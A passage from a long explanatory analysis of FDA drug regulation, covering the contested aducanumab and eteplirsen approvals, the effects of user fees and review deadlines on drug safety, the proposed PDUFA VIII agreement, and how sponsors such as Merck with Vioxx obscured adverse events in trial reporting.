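Reanalysis alone would not have caught Kirkman-Campbell. Her forms described real people with real medical files, which made the fraud harder to detect than if she had invented the patients too. Statistical checks can sometimes reveal a clumsy forgery, such as identical blood results from several patients or a site where no patient ever reports feeling sick, but the data may look normal if the forger adds a few headaches and dropouts. Reanalysis also fails when a sponsor changes genuine data before submitting them, as the FDA's successful rerun of the Tavneos analysis showed.

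Cetero Research, a laboratory, tested blood samples for drug companies, and many generic drugs reached the market partly based on its tests. FDA inspectors found records of chemists doing laboratory work at times when they were not in the building, and Cetero admitted misconduct. The agency left the drugs on sale and refused to name them, and some of the suspect tests entered the scientific literature unchallenged, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. The FDA replied that the problems looked serious but had turned out not to endanger patients, a judgement doctors could hardly check without knowing which drugs it covered.

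### When officials overrule reviewers

Reviewers can also find a weakness but fail to persuade their superiors. Under accelerated approval, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The sponsor must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. "Reasonably likely" is a vague standard, so officials have a good deal of discretion in applying it.

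Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two identical trials to see whether the drug slowed mental decline, and stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose had declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo in one trial and 2 per cent more in the other.

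FDA staff worked with Biogen to explain the difference, and the company applied for ordinary approval. The agency's statistical reviewer objected, and in November 2020 the advisory committee's 11 members voted on four questions, which are shortened here.

| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the positive trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
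| Does an earlier, smaller trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, is the positive trial primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA then changed the basis for approval. It analysed the reduction in plaques and, in June 2021, granted accelerated approval on that surrogate measure without asking the committee whether this was justified. Three committee members resigned in protest. The statistical reviewer called the new analysis unacceptable because Biogen had designed the trials to measure mental decline. The reviewer also saw no convincing link between fewer plaques and a benefit to patients.

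The agency's defenders had serious arguments. In the positive trial, patients who lost more plaque tended to do better, and similar drugs in development had given consistent results. Patients also had few other options. The lead clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacology office disagreed with the statistician and wanted full approval, so senior officials were choosing between conflicting recommendations from their own staff.

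Later evidence partly supports those officials. In 2023 a further trial confirmed that lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, has a clinical benefit. This makes amyloid removal more credible as a surrogate but doesn't show that aducanumab works. Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial, so a clear answer is unlikely.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab. The FDA's files recorded five meetings with Biogen between July 2019 and July 2020, while a congressional investigation had counted at least 40. Without minutes, nobody can tell how much those meetings influenced the decision.

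The second drug was eteplirsen, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. In 12 patients, the drug raised average dystrophin from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal. The review team thought this increase was too small to help, and most of the outside advisers also found the evidence insufficient. The head of the drug centre approved it anyway in 2016, partly because she expected the company to run out of money for research if she refused. One of her senior officials formally appealed, but the commissioner upheld her decision. By 2024, the confirmatory trial had still not shown a benefit.

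That decision also influenced later ones. The FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on dystrophin. A reviewer of one of them did not think it clearly met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

Reviewers came to support the third drug, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, after three rounds of review. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not get the drug off the market until 2023.

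The inspector general's staff reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found three doubtful. All three were among ten drugs the staff had deliberately included because people they interviewed considered them worrying. The 14 drugs they picked at random raised no such concerns, so the review does not show that one in eight accelerated approvals is doubtful. The staff did not judge whether any of the approvals was medically right.

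The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials from across the agency, must advise on an application. Possible triggers were disagreement among reviewers, serious doubts from an advisory committee, and reliance on an analysis outside the original plan. Aducanumab would have met all three. The FDA answered that requiring the council's advice would waste the time of officials from other centres and might disqualify some of them from deciding a later appeal. It offered instead to involve the leaders of the centre handling the drug. But those leaders had backed both aducanumab and eteplirsen, so involving them would have added little independent scrutiny in either case. In May 2026 the Office of Inspector General closed the recommendation as unimplemented and closed a second one, on keeping proper records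 of meetings with sponsors, as implemented.

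## Whether industry fees compromise the regulator

Critics of approvals such as aducanumab's often argue that the user fees drug companies pay the FDA lead to regulatory capture. In fiscal 2025, these fees covered 77 per cent of the cost of reviewing new drugs.

### What companies pay and what they get for it

Until 1992 taxpayers paid for drug reviews, and the FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. The average review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and hire more staff, and in return the agency promised to decide faster. By 2001 the average review took 19 months.

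For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit a marketing application with clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, counting each strength of a drug separately, up to five per application. The application fee equals 3 to 15 per cent of the cost of one pivotal trial. Companies with a drug for a rare disease usually pay no application fee, and a small business can get its first one waived. In fiscal 2025 the FDA charged the equivalent of 68 full application fees and waived or excused about 51.

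In return for the fees, the FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. The ten-month goal dates from 1997, when Congress shortened the original deadline (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, and it can meet them by refusing a drug, so a deadline doesn't by itself force an approval.

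The FDA's power to collect the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets deadlines and other goals. Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Because the agency could not run without the money, members of Congress tend to treat renewal as a must-pass bill, and they attach other changes in drug law to it.

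Congress meant the fees to add to tax funding, so the law requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of tax money on drug review each year. Since 1997 that minimum has risen only with consumer prices, while fees have also risen with the agency's workload and its new commitments to industry. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* puts actual spending at $399 million from taxes and $1.36 billion from fees. Fees therefore covered about 77 per cent of the spending, up from 7 per cent in 1993.

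Regulators elsewhere depend on fees even more. The journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ* in 2022 that industry supplied 89 per cent of the European Medicines Agency's budget, 86 per cent of the budget of Britain's MHRA and 96 per cent of the budget of Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration. Her figure for the FDA, based on a broader definition of its drug work, was 65 per cent.

### The capture argument

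The argument that industry fees compromise the FDA has three premises: fees make the agency depend on the companies it regulates, this dependence leads it to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused or studied for longer, and patients suffer because they take drugs that are more dangerous or less effective than they should be. Any of these could be false while the others are true. An agency can need the money and still judge honestly, and a decision made faster under industry pressure might save more patients than it harms.

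The agency depends on fees from the industry as a whole. Fees and taxes together paid for the work of 5,153 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. If the fees had stopped at the end of that year, the agency's reserves would have lasted about 11 and a half weeks. The agency's authority to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September 2022, and the president signed the renewal that day.

The FDA depends much less on any single company. It pools the fees, and a company owes the application fee on submission, whatever the FDA decides. The FDA refunds three-quarters of the fee if it won't accept the application for review, but nothing if it rejects the drug after reviewing it. The FDA approved 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard applications filed in fiscal 2024 in the first round of review.

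The FDA gains almost nothing financially from approving a drug, even though each approved product brings in an annual fee, because a formula fixes the total revenue for the year and the agency divides this among the products it expects to bill. About 2,800 products are billed, so adding one more would reduce every other bill by about $150. A refusal does cost the agency a little, because a company that paid for its first application can resubmit it for free and the FDA must review it again.

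Some of the most disputed approvals brought in no application fee. Eteplirsen and Tavneos, for example, were exempt because they treat rare diseases. In the case of Tavneos, the FDA also acted against a company that was taking part in negotiations with it. The agency's minutes of a session on 26 March list an employee of Amgen, which sells Tavneos, among the industry's negotiators (FDA, 2026). A month later the agency proposed to withdraw the drug.

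### What the industry can influence

Companies have a better chance of influencing the FDA's priorities than of buying a particular approval. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 negotiating sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, on subjects from finance to safety monitoring. Over about the same period, the agency held three meetings with patient groups, consumer groups and other outsiders. The law requires the FDA to consult these groups at least monthly during the talks, but they don't negotiate. FDA minutes of one session with industry show that companies proposed a change to the draft letter, the agency accepted it, and the two sides then agreed on the wording.

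A trade association is unlikely to negotiate for stricter trials, and the goals in the letter are mostly about speed, meetings and staffing. The agreement also affects which work the fees pay for. At first the FDA could spend fees only on work done between receiving an application and deciding on it. Congress later allowed it to spend them on earlier advice to companies and on monitoring drugs after approval. The FDA still can't use the fees for reviewing advertisements for drugs already on the market, or for most enforcement after approval.

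The rule meant to keep company fees from replacing tax funding for drug review can also take money from the FDA's other work. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* warns that when Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises, the agency may have to cut other activities to spend the required minimum of tax money on drug review. The FDA also regulates most food, so these cuts could leave it with fewer food inspectors.

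BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) defends the system by arguing that fees add to public money without changing the safety standard. BIO, a trade association for biotechnology companies, helped negotiate the agreement, but it is right about the legal standard. The law requires the same "substantial evidence" whether or not a company pays the fee. Reviewers could still apply the standard less carefully if they have less time.

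If industry fees themselves made regulators lenient, European regulators, which rely on them more, should be more lenient than the FDA, but the record is mixed. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021, six months after the FDA had approved it, and Europe revoked Tavneos's approval while the drug was still on sale in America. But Europe also approved olaparib for a wider group of prostate cancer patients than the FDA did. Three drugs are too few to settle the question, especially as the agencies differ in much besides funding.

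### Approvals just before the deadline

The best-known evidence that the fee system changes decisions concerns its deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined when the FDA approved new drugs and what happened to them afterwards, using approval times going back to 1950. Once the FDA had deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them.

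They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the first group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). These intervals are very wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so a few cases have a large effect on the estimate.

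FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support its conclusion. Carpenter conceded mistakes that July but said that the FDA's records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, the FDA had approved 88 drugs close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15 per cent of them later had a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying two or three would noticeably change the percentage. Carpenter maintained that his conclusion still held.

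Even with perfect data, the study would leave two explanations open. Reviewers might hurry as the deadline approaches and miss something, or drugs with worrying data might take longer to review, so that more of them end up near the deadline, in which case hurry did no harm. The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had the slowest reviews, and this counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the group also included the easy cases that the agency had approved early.

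In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their data on advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion near the end of a review. A reviewer who has an unexplained liver signal in month nine, for example, might not have time for another round of questions to the company.

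A separate team led by Nicholas Downing found a smaller effect in *JAMA* in 2017. It followed 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. About a third had a safety event, usually a new boxed warning or a public alert, and only three were withdrawn. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near their deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). However, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, when they should have had the most if speed alone caused harm. The simplest explanation is that the fastest reviews were of drugs with clear evidence. This makes it more likely that some of the extra events near the deadline also occurred because those drugs were harder to assess.

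Studies that compare drugs approved before and after the 1992 user-fee law are harder to interpret. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that safety withdrawals had risen only slightly, from 3.1 per cent of new drugs approved in 1986–1992 to 3.5 per cent of those approved in 1993–2000. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Cassie Frank and colleagues, 2014) also counted boxed warnings. Within 16 years of approval, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law had a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 earlier ones. Frank and colleagues wrote that they could not show the law caused the difference. The FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, partly because fees now pay for some of its safety monitoring, and better monitoring would make newer drugs look more dangerous.

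### What faster reviews are worth

Slow reviews also harm patients, though the victims are harder to identify because nobody files an adverse event report when a patient dies waiting for a drug. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a 14-month delay would allow nearly 1,200 preventable deaths.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) tried to compare the benefits and harms of the fee laws. They estimated how much sooner the laws had brought drugs to market and what the earlier sales were worth to patients and companies. The gains were equivalent to between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. They put the extreme upper limit of the harm at 56,000 life-years lost, based on drugs that companies submitted in the first ten years of the fees and that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. On these figures, the laws did far more good than harm.

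The economists calculated the benefit by adding up economic gains, including the companies' profits, and converting the money into life-years, not by counting patients who survived. The estimate of harm is also less cautious than it sounds. If each of the 27,000 to 55,000 deaths in David Graham's disputed Vioxx estimate shortened a life by only five years, that drug alone would account for 135,000 to 275,000 lost life-years, about as much as the whole estimated benefit. But a slower review might not have kept Vioxx off the market, since the decisive evidence came from a trial that ended years after approval. Estimating harm from withdrawals also leaves out drugs that are still on sale but don't work.

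The fee programme probably helped patients on balance in its first decade, if only because earlier reviews were so slow. That early benefit is weaker support for today's deadlines, because an extra month to review a difficult drug would be a short delay compared with the 14 months saved when the average review fell from 33 months to 19.

### Money and deadlines

The same 1992 law introduced fees and review deadlines, so comparing drugs from before and after it can't separate their effects. In 2003, Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that reviews became faster as the FDA gained staff, and that the source of the money made little difference. Congress could therefore have achieved the same speed by paying for the staff with taxes. But the study measured how long reviews took, so it can't rule out that industry money affects their quality.

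Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) studied time pressure that does not come from fee agreements in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in those surges were associated with more hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Officials apparently try to finish pending work before a break. Since industry fees do not create these deadlines, the results suggest that haste can lower the quality of a review whoever funds it.

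The studies give moderate support to the claim that deadlines cause some safety problems, and very little to the claim that fees buy approvals. The two issues are connected because companies pay the fees in return for the deadlines. But a government worried about rushed reviews could relax the deadlines and keep the fees. Carpenter and his co-authors proposed roughly this in 2008, recommending "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. Abolishing the fees but keeping the deadlines would leave reviewers just as rushed, and taxpayers would have to provide about $1.4 billion a year, or $4 per American.

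Even supporters of the fees accept some of the concern. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, credits the fees with faster and more predictable decisions, but lists the risk that deadlines erode deliberation late in a review as one of the system's problems.

### The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current agreement expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and industry finished negotiating its successor in May 2026, and the agency published the proposed commitment letter in August. The deadlines for reviewing new drugs stay the same (Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*). Most of the changes are about fees, meetings and factories.

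| | Current agreement | Proposal for 2028–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most new drugs | Ten months, or six for priority drugs | The same |
| Factory inspection finds problems that could block approval | No extension specifically for talks about the findings | The FDA may extend the deadline once, by three months |
| Application with data from a US phase I trial | Full fee | Half the fee, if the trial began after 1 October 2027 |
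| Small-business waiver | Open to foreign companies | US companies only |
| First request to add a common disease to the label of a fee-exempt rare-disease drug | No fee | Half of a full application fee |

The proposal would also reduce the base for calculating fee revenue by $48.3 million, mostly because the agency expects administrative savings, and would reserve money to return staffing to its 2025 level (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). It would have the FDA prioritize companies' questions about the protocols of planned pivotal trials. This could improve the evidence, because a poor comparison or endpoint is much easier to correct before a trial than after it.

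The three-month extension would relieve some of the pressure near a deadline, but only for factory problems, so a reviewer with doubts about heart attacks in the pivotal trial would not get more time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the extension as discretionary.

Under the proposal, outside contractors would study the first round of review and recommend ways to reduce missed deadlines, extensions and "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve a drug and explains why. Avoiding letters about problems that a company could have fixed earlier would help everyone, and some of the letters are of this kind. But the proposal includes no similar study of drugs that the agency approved and later regretted approving.

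Consumer and patient groups objected at a meeting in April that the fee agreement had no measure of whether the fees were producing faster and safer drugs, according to FDA minutes (2026). They wanted goals for safety and effectiveness as well as efficiency, more openness about how the FDA evaluates endpoints, and reassurance that it had enough staff. Several also criticised the exclusion of independent researchers from planned meetings between the FDA and companies about Sentinel, the agency's system for finding drug risks in health records. Public Citizen and Doctors for America were among the groups at the April meeting.

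In May the groups asked the agency to publish its proposed changes to the law along with the commitment letter. The FDA (2026) agreed only to consider this, because it would depart from past practice. The request matters because the new fee rules need legislation and are not in the letter.

Public comments closed on 16 October. The FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress has until the end of September to pass a law. The main trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, support the deal. Congress could add the outcome measures that the groups want, but it has a record of accepting negotiated terms, so large changes to the agreement itself are unlikely.

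### Pressure from politicians

Supporters of fees also argue that an agency funded by taxes would be more exposed to political pressure. This is a reasonable concern, since a senator who wants a local company's drug approved could threaten the agency's budget. But fees offer less protection than supporters suggest. Each year Congress must authorise the amount the FDA may collect, every five years it must renew the whole fee system, and the president still appoints the commissioner.

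Politicians have intervened in drug decisions throughout the fee era. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. A federal judge later ruled that her decision was political and unjustified. In March 2020, after President Trump had publicly praised hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19, the FDA authorised its emergency use in some hospital patients. It revoked the authorisation in June, the same month as the RECOVERY trial's negative result.

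Newer programmes give political appointees more say over individual drugs. In 2025 the FDA began awarding national priority vouchers, promising a decision within one or two months to companies that serve goals such as making drugs in the United States or lowering their prices. This deadline is much shorter than any in the fee agreement, and officials choose which companies get it. If rushing to meet a ten-month deadline causes mistakes, these reviews deserve at least as much attention, though it is too early to know how safe the drugs are.

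Fee money has not protected the FDA's staff either. In 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, although it promised to spare drug reviewers. The agency now seems to have more trouble hiring people than raising money. The fee programme planned 82 new positions for fiscal 2025, and the agency filled 24 of them. Its unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million that year, and it expected them to reach about $600 million by September 2026.

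Its leaders have changed quickly too. Richard Pazdur, a veteran cancer reviewer, became head of the drug centre in November 2025 and decided to retire about three weeks later. Commissioner Makary resigned on 12 May 2026 (Inquisitr, *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, 2026), and Diamantas ran the agency temporarily. The White House nominated Heidi Overton as permanent commissioner but withdrew her name in November as Republican support in the Senate weakened (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner, one of his advisers and a former FDA official, would become acting commissioner.

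Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Brenner lacks Senate confirmation, which may make it harder for her to refuse a request from Kennedy, the secretary who chose her. An acting commissioner can still run the agency competently, and Kennedy says Brenner has the respect of its career staff. No one has shown that the leadership turnover changed the FDA's decision on any particular drug. Brenner's decision on Tavneos may be an early test.

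## How adverse events are missed or suppressed

Part of the industry's fees pays for monitoring drugs after approval, because some harms appear only once many more people take a drug. Any harm during treatment counts as an adverse event, even a leg broken in a fall from a ladder. An adverse reaction is a harm that the drug caused. Doctors can seldom be certain that a drug harmed a particular patient, so regulators call a harm a suspected reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. A safety signal is information that points to a possible new harm, such as four reports of liver failure in young patients. It needs investigation and may turn out to be a coincidence.

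Some harms come to light late because they are too rare for the trials to show, not because a company covered them up. Others are in the trial records, but the sponsor has counted or described them in a way that makes them hard to see. Sometimes the sponsor knows about a harm and doesn't tell the regulator.

### Harms that a trial can't show

If 3,000 patients take a painkiller and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, the usual cutoff for ruling out a rate. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 divided by n when none of n patients has the harm. If a million people then took the painkiller, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 cases of liver failure.

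Many drugs reach the market after fewer than 3,000 people have taken them. For long-term treatments, international guidelines recommend giving the drug to about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm, the yearly rate could still be 3 per cent.

The rule of three works only for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Older people often have heart attacks anyway, so researchers must compare the number on the drug with the number in the control group. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients on placebo have a heart attack in a year, and the drug raises this to 15, which would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million users. If a trial with 1,000 patients in each group found these numbers, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.3, and the company could truthfully report no significant difference.

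Voluntary reports are a poor check on harms like heart attacks, because a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has one will probably blame age. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious reactions go unreported. They tested whether British family doctors' records could have revealed the heart risk of Vioxx (rofecoxib) sooner. For 3,218 users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004, they checked whether patients were more likely to have been taking the drug just before the event than in earlier periods. Using only the first two years of records, they found that the rate of these events was nearly four times as high on the drug as off it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3).

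The same method gave a ratio of only 1.8 over the full five years. A comparison with other Vioxx users gave 1.2 and needed three years of records to detect the risk. The researchers also knew which harm to look for. Growing use of the drug may have inflated the higher estimates, because patients are more likely to be taking a new drug in recent months than in earlier ones, even if it is harmless.

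### How recorded harms disappear from view

Doctors at trial sites describe harms in their own words, and the sponsor converts their descriptions into standard terms. A vague term can hide a serious event, as when the sponsor of Study 329 coded suicidal behaviour in teenagers as "emotional lability". Splitting related events across several terms can also hide a pattern of harm. If six patients taking a painkiller have heart trouble and the sponsor lists two under chest pain, two under palpitations and two under abnormal heart tracings, no row of the adverse events table looks alarming.

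The doctor also judges whether the drug could have caused the harm. Even a sincere judgement of "unrelated" may be wrong, because a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other. In a randomised trial, it is safer to compare the total number of events in each group. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) describes a trial of Vioxx (rofecoxib) in people with Alzheimer's disease. The published article on that trial reported no drug-related deaths, but it listed nine "non-drug related" deaths on Vioxx and two on placebo, in groups of equal size.

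A sponsor can also stop counting harms before the trial ends, or count them only in patients who are still taking the drug. If a painkiller makes some patients breathless and they quit, the second method leaves out a heart attack a month later. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in the group to which they were randomised, even after they stop treatment. But if a drug does harm only while people take it, including the months after they stop will dilute the difference between the groups, so a careful reviewer looks at both kinds of analysis.

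Pooling several trials can reveal a harm too rare to detect in any one of them, but it can also hide one. Suppose a year-long trial finds 12 heart attacks on the drug and 4 on placebo. If the sponsor adds several trials that were too short to reveal the risk, with 20 heart attacks in each group, the totals become 32 and 24, and the drug appears to raise the risk by a third instead of tripling it.

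Finally, a company or researcher can leave a whole study unpublished. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers did not publish it at the time, and doctors kept prescribing similar drugs.

### What sponsors must report, and when

US reporting deadlines depend on whether an event is serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it kills a patient, threatens life, requires a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. It is unexpected if it does not appear in the drug's label or, before approval, in the safety information that the sponsor gives to trial doctors.

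| Stage | Who reports to whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| During trials | Trial doctor to sponsor | Any serious adverse event | Immediately |
| During trials | Sponsor to FDA | A serious, unexpected event that the drug may have caused | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies; 7 days after hearing of it if it is fatal or life-threatening |
| During trials | Sponsor to FDA | A summary of the year's safety findings | Once a year |
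| During FDA review | Sponsor to FDA | New safety data since the marketing application | Four months after submission |
| After approval | Company to FDA | A serious, unexpected event, wherever it happened | 15 days after hearing of it |
| After approval | Company to FDA | Other adverse events | Every three months for three years, then yearly |

Doctors in ordinary practice have no general duty to report reactions to the FDA. Reporting deadlines also work better for single cases than for patterns. A company knows when it has heard about one patient with liver failure, but it learns that more patients are dying in one trial group than in the other only when someone adds up the deaths and decides the difference is meaningful.

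### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck designed the VIGOR trial to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds than naproxen, an older painkiller. It randomised 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of stomach problems, but more patients had heart attacks on it than on naproxen. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 reported the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which it gave as 0.2. Berman argues in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021) that this obscured the danger, since few readers would have worked out that Vioxx carried four to five times the risk.

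The article also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. The journal's editors published the corrected figures in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) after lawyers in the Vioxx litigation obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000. The memo showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

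| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three cases | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All, with the three cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, without the three cases | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, with the three cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

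The overall difference was significant even without the three cases. They mattered more to the results for patients who did not need aspirin to protect their hearts, who made up most of the trial. The article had suggested that the danger was mainly to patients who did need it.

Merck said that the three heart attacks came after a preset cut-off date, that they did not materially change the conclusions, and that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000, according to MM&M, a trade magazine. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the article's authors, told Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board had chosen the date. The journal's editors replied in 2006 that the count of heart attacks had stopped a month before the count of stomach problems, and that nobody had told them. Counting benefits for longer than harms favours the drug, whoever sets the date. Between the cut-off and the end of the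 trial, each group gained about 383 patient-years of treatment, with three heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen.

The FDA did know about the heart attacks. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it thought protected the heart by making blood less likely to clot. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the agency, wrote that no placebo-controlled trial supported this theory. The FDA's advisers discussed the problem in February 2001, but the label carried no warning about it until April 2002, nearly two years after Merck submitted the trial.

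### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. Merck was also running placebo-controlled trials of whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001 one of its statisticians combined two of them in an intention-to-treat analysis and found that the death rate on Vioxx was about three times as high as on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.8). In July the company sent the FDA a safety report with different counts and concluded that the deaths showed no specific increased risk.

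| Count | Trial 091, Vioxx and placebo deaths | Trial 078, Vioxx and placebo deaths | Total, Vioxx and placebo deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 and 3 | 21 and 9 | 34 and 12 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 | 29 and 17 |

The April and July counts each include 46 deaths, but not the same ones. For trial 078, the July report counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of its end, which removed six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. For trial 091, it included deaths up to three months after the trial, which added one on Vioxx and five on placebo. Both choices made Vioxx look safer. A simple test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.001 for the April totals and 0.07 for the July totals.

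The FDA was worried even by the figures it had. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics boards knew about the excess deaths, and whether they thought trial 078 should continue. Merck answered that the differences were small and probably due to chance. It also said that the trial had no safety monitoring board, and that Merck had not given the ethics boards the figures because it saw no safety problem and the trial was still blinded. The trial continued for about two more years, and another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. In the final data from both trials, Psaty and Kronmal counted 57 deaths on Vioxx, 21 of them from heart disease, and 29 on placebo, 6 of them from heart disease.

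Merck called the accusation false or misleading and said it had given the FDA complete mortality data, according to American Medical News' *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008). That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the FDA did not receive the intention-to-treat figures until 2003. Merck also objected that its critics had worked for people suing it. Kronmal had been a paid expert for the plaintiffs, but Psaty had not taken part in the litigation.

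There is a better argument for leaving out late deaths. In trial 078, 12 of the 22 patients who died after stopping their assigned treatment had stopped more than 48 weeks earlier, and it is hard to believe that a painkiller's effect would last that long. But 11 of those 12 had been on Vioxx, and the trial's plan called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety.

In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx to see when its cardiovascular risk could have become apparent. Using the data available by June 2001, they found that patients on Vioxx had 35 per cent more deaths and clot-related events, such as heart attacks and strokes, than patients on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 96). By September 2004, when Merck withdrew the drug, the figure was 43 per cent (16 to 76). According to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*, six of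 the trials, with 36 per cent of the patients studied before the trial that led to the withdrawal, had never been published.

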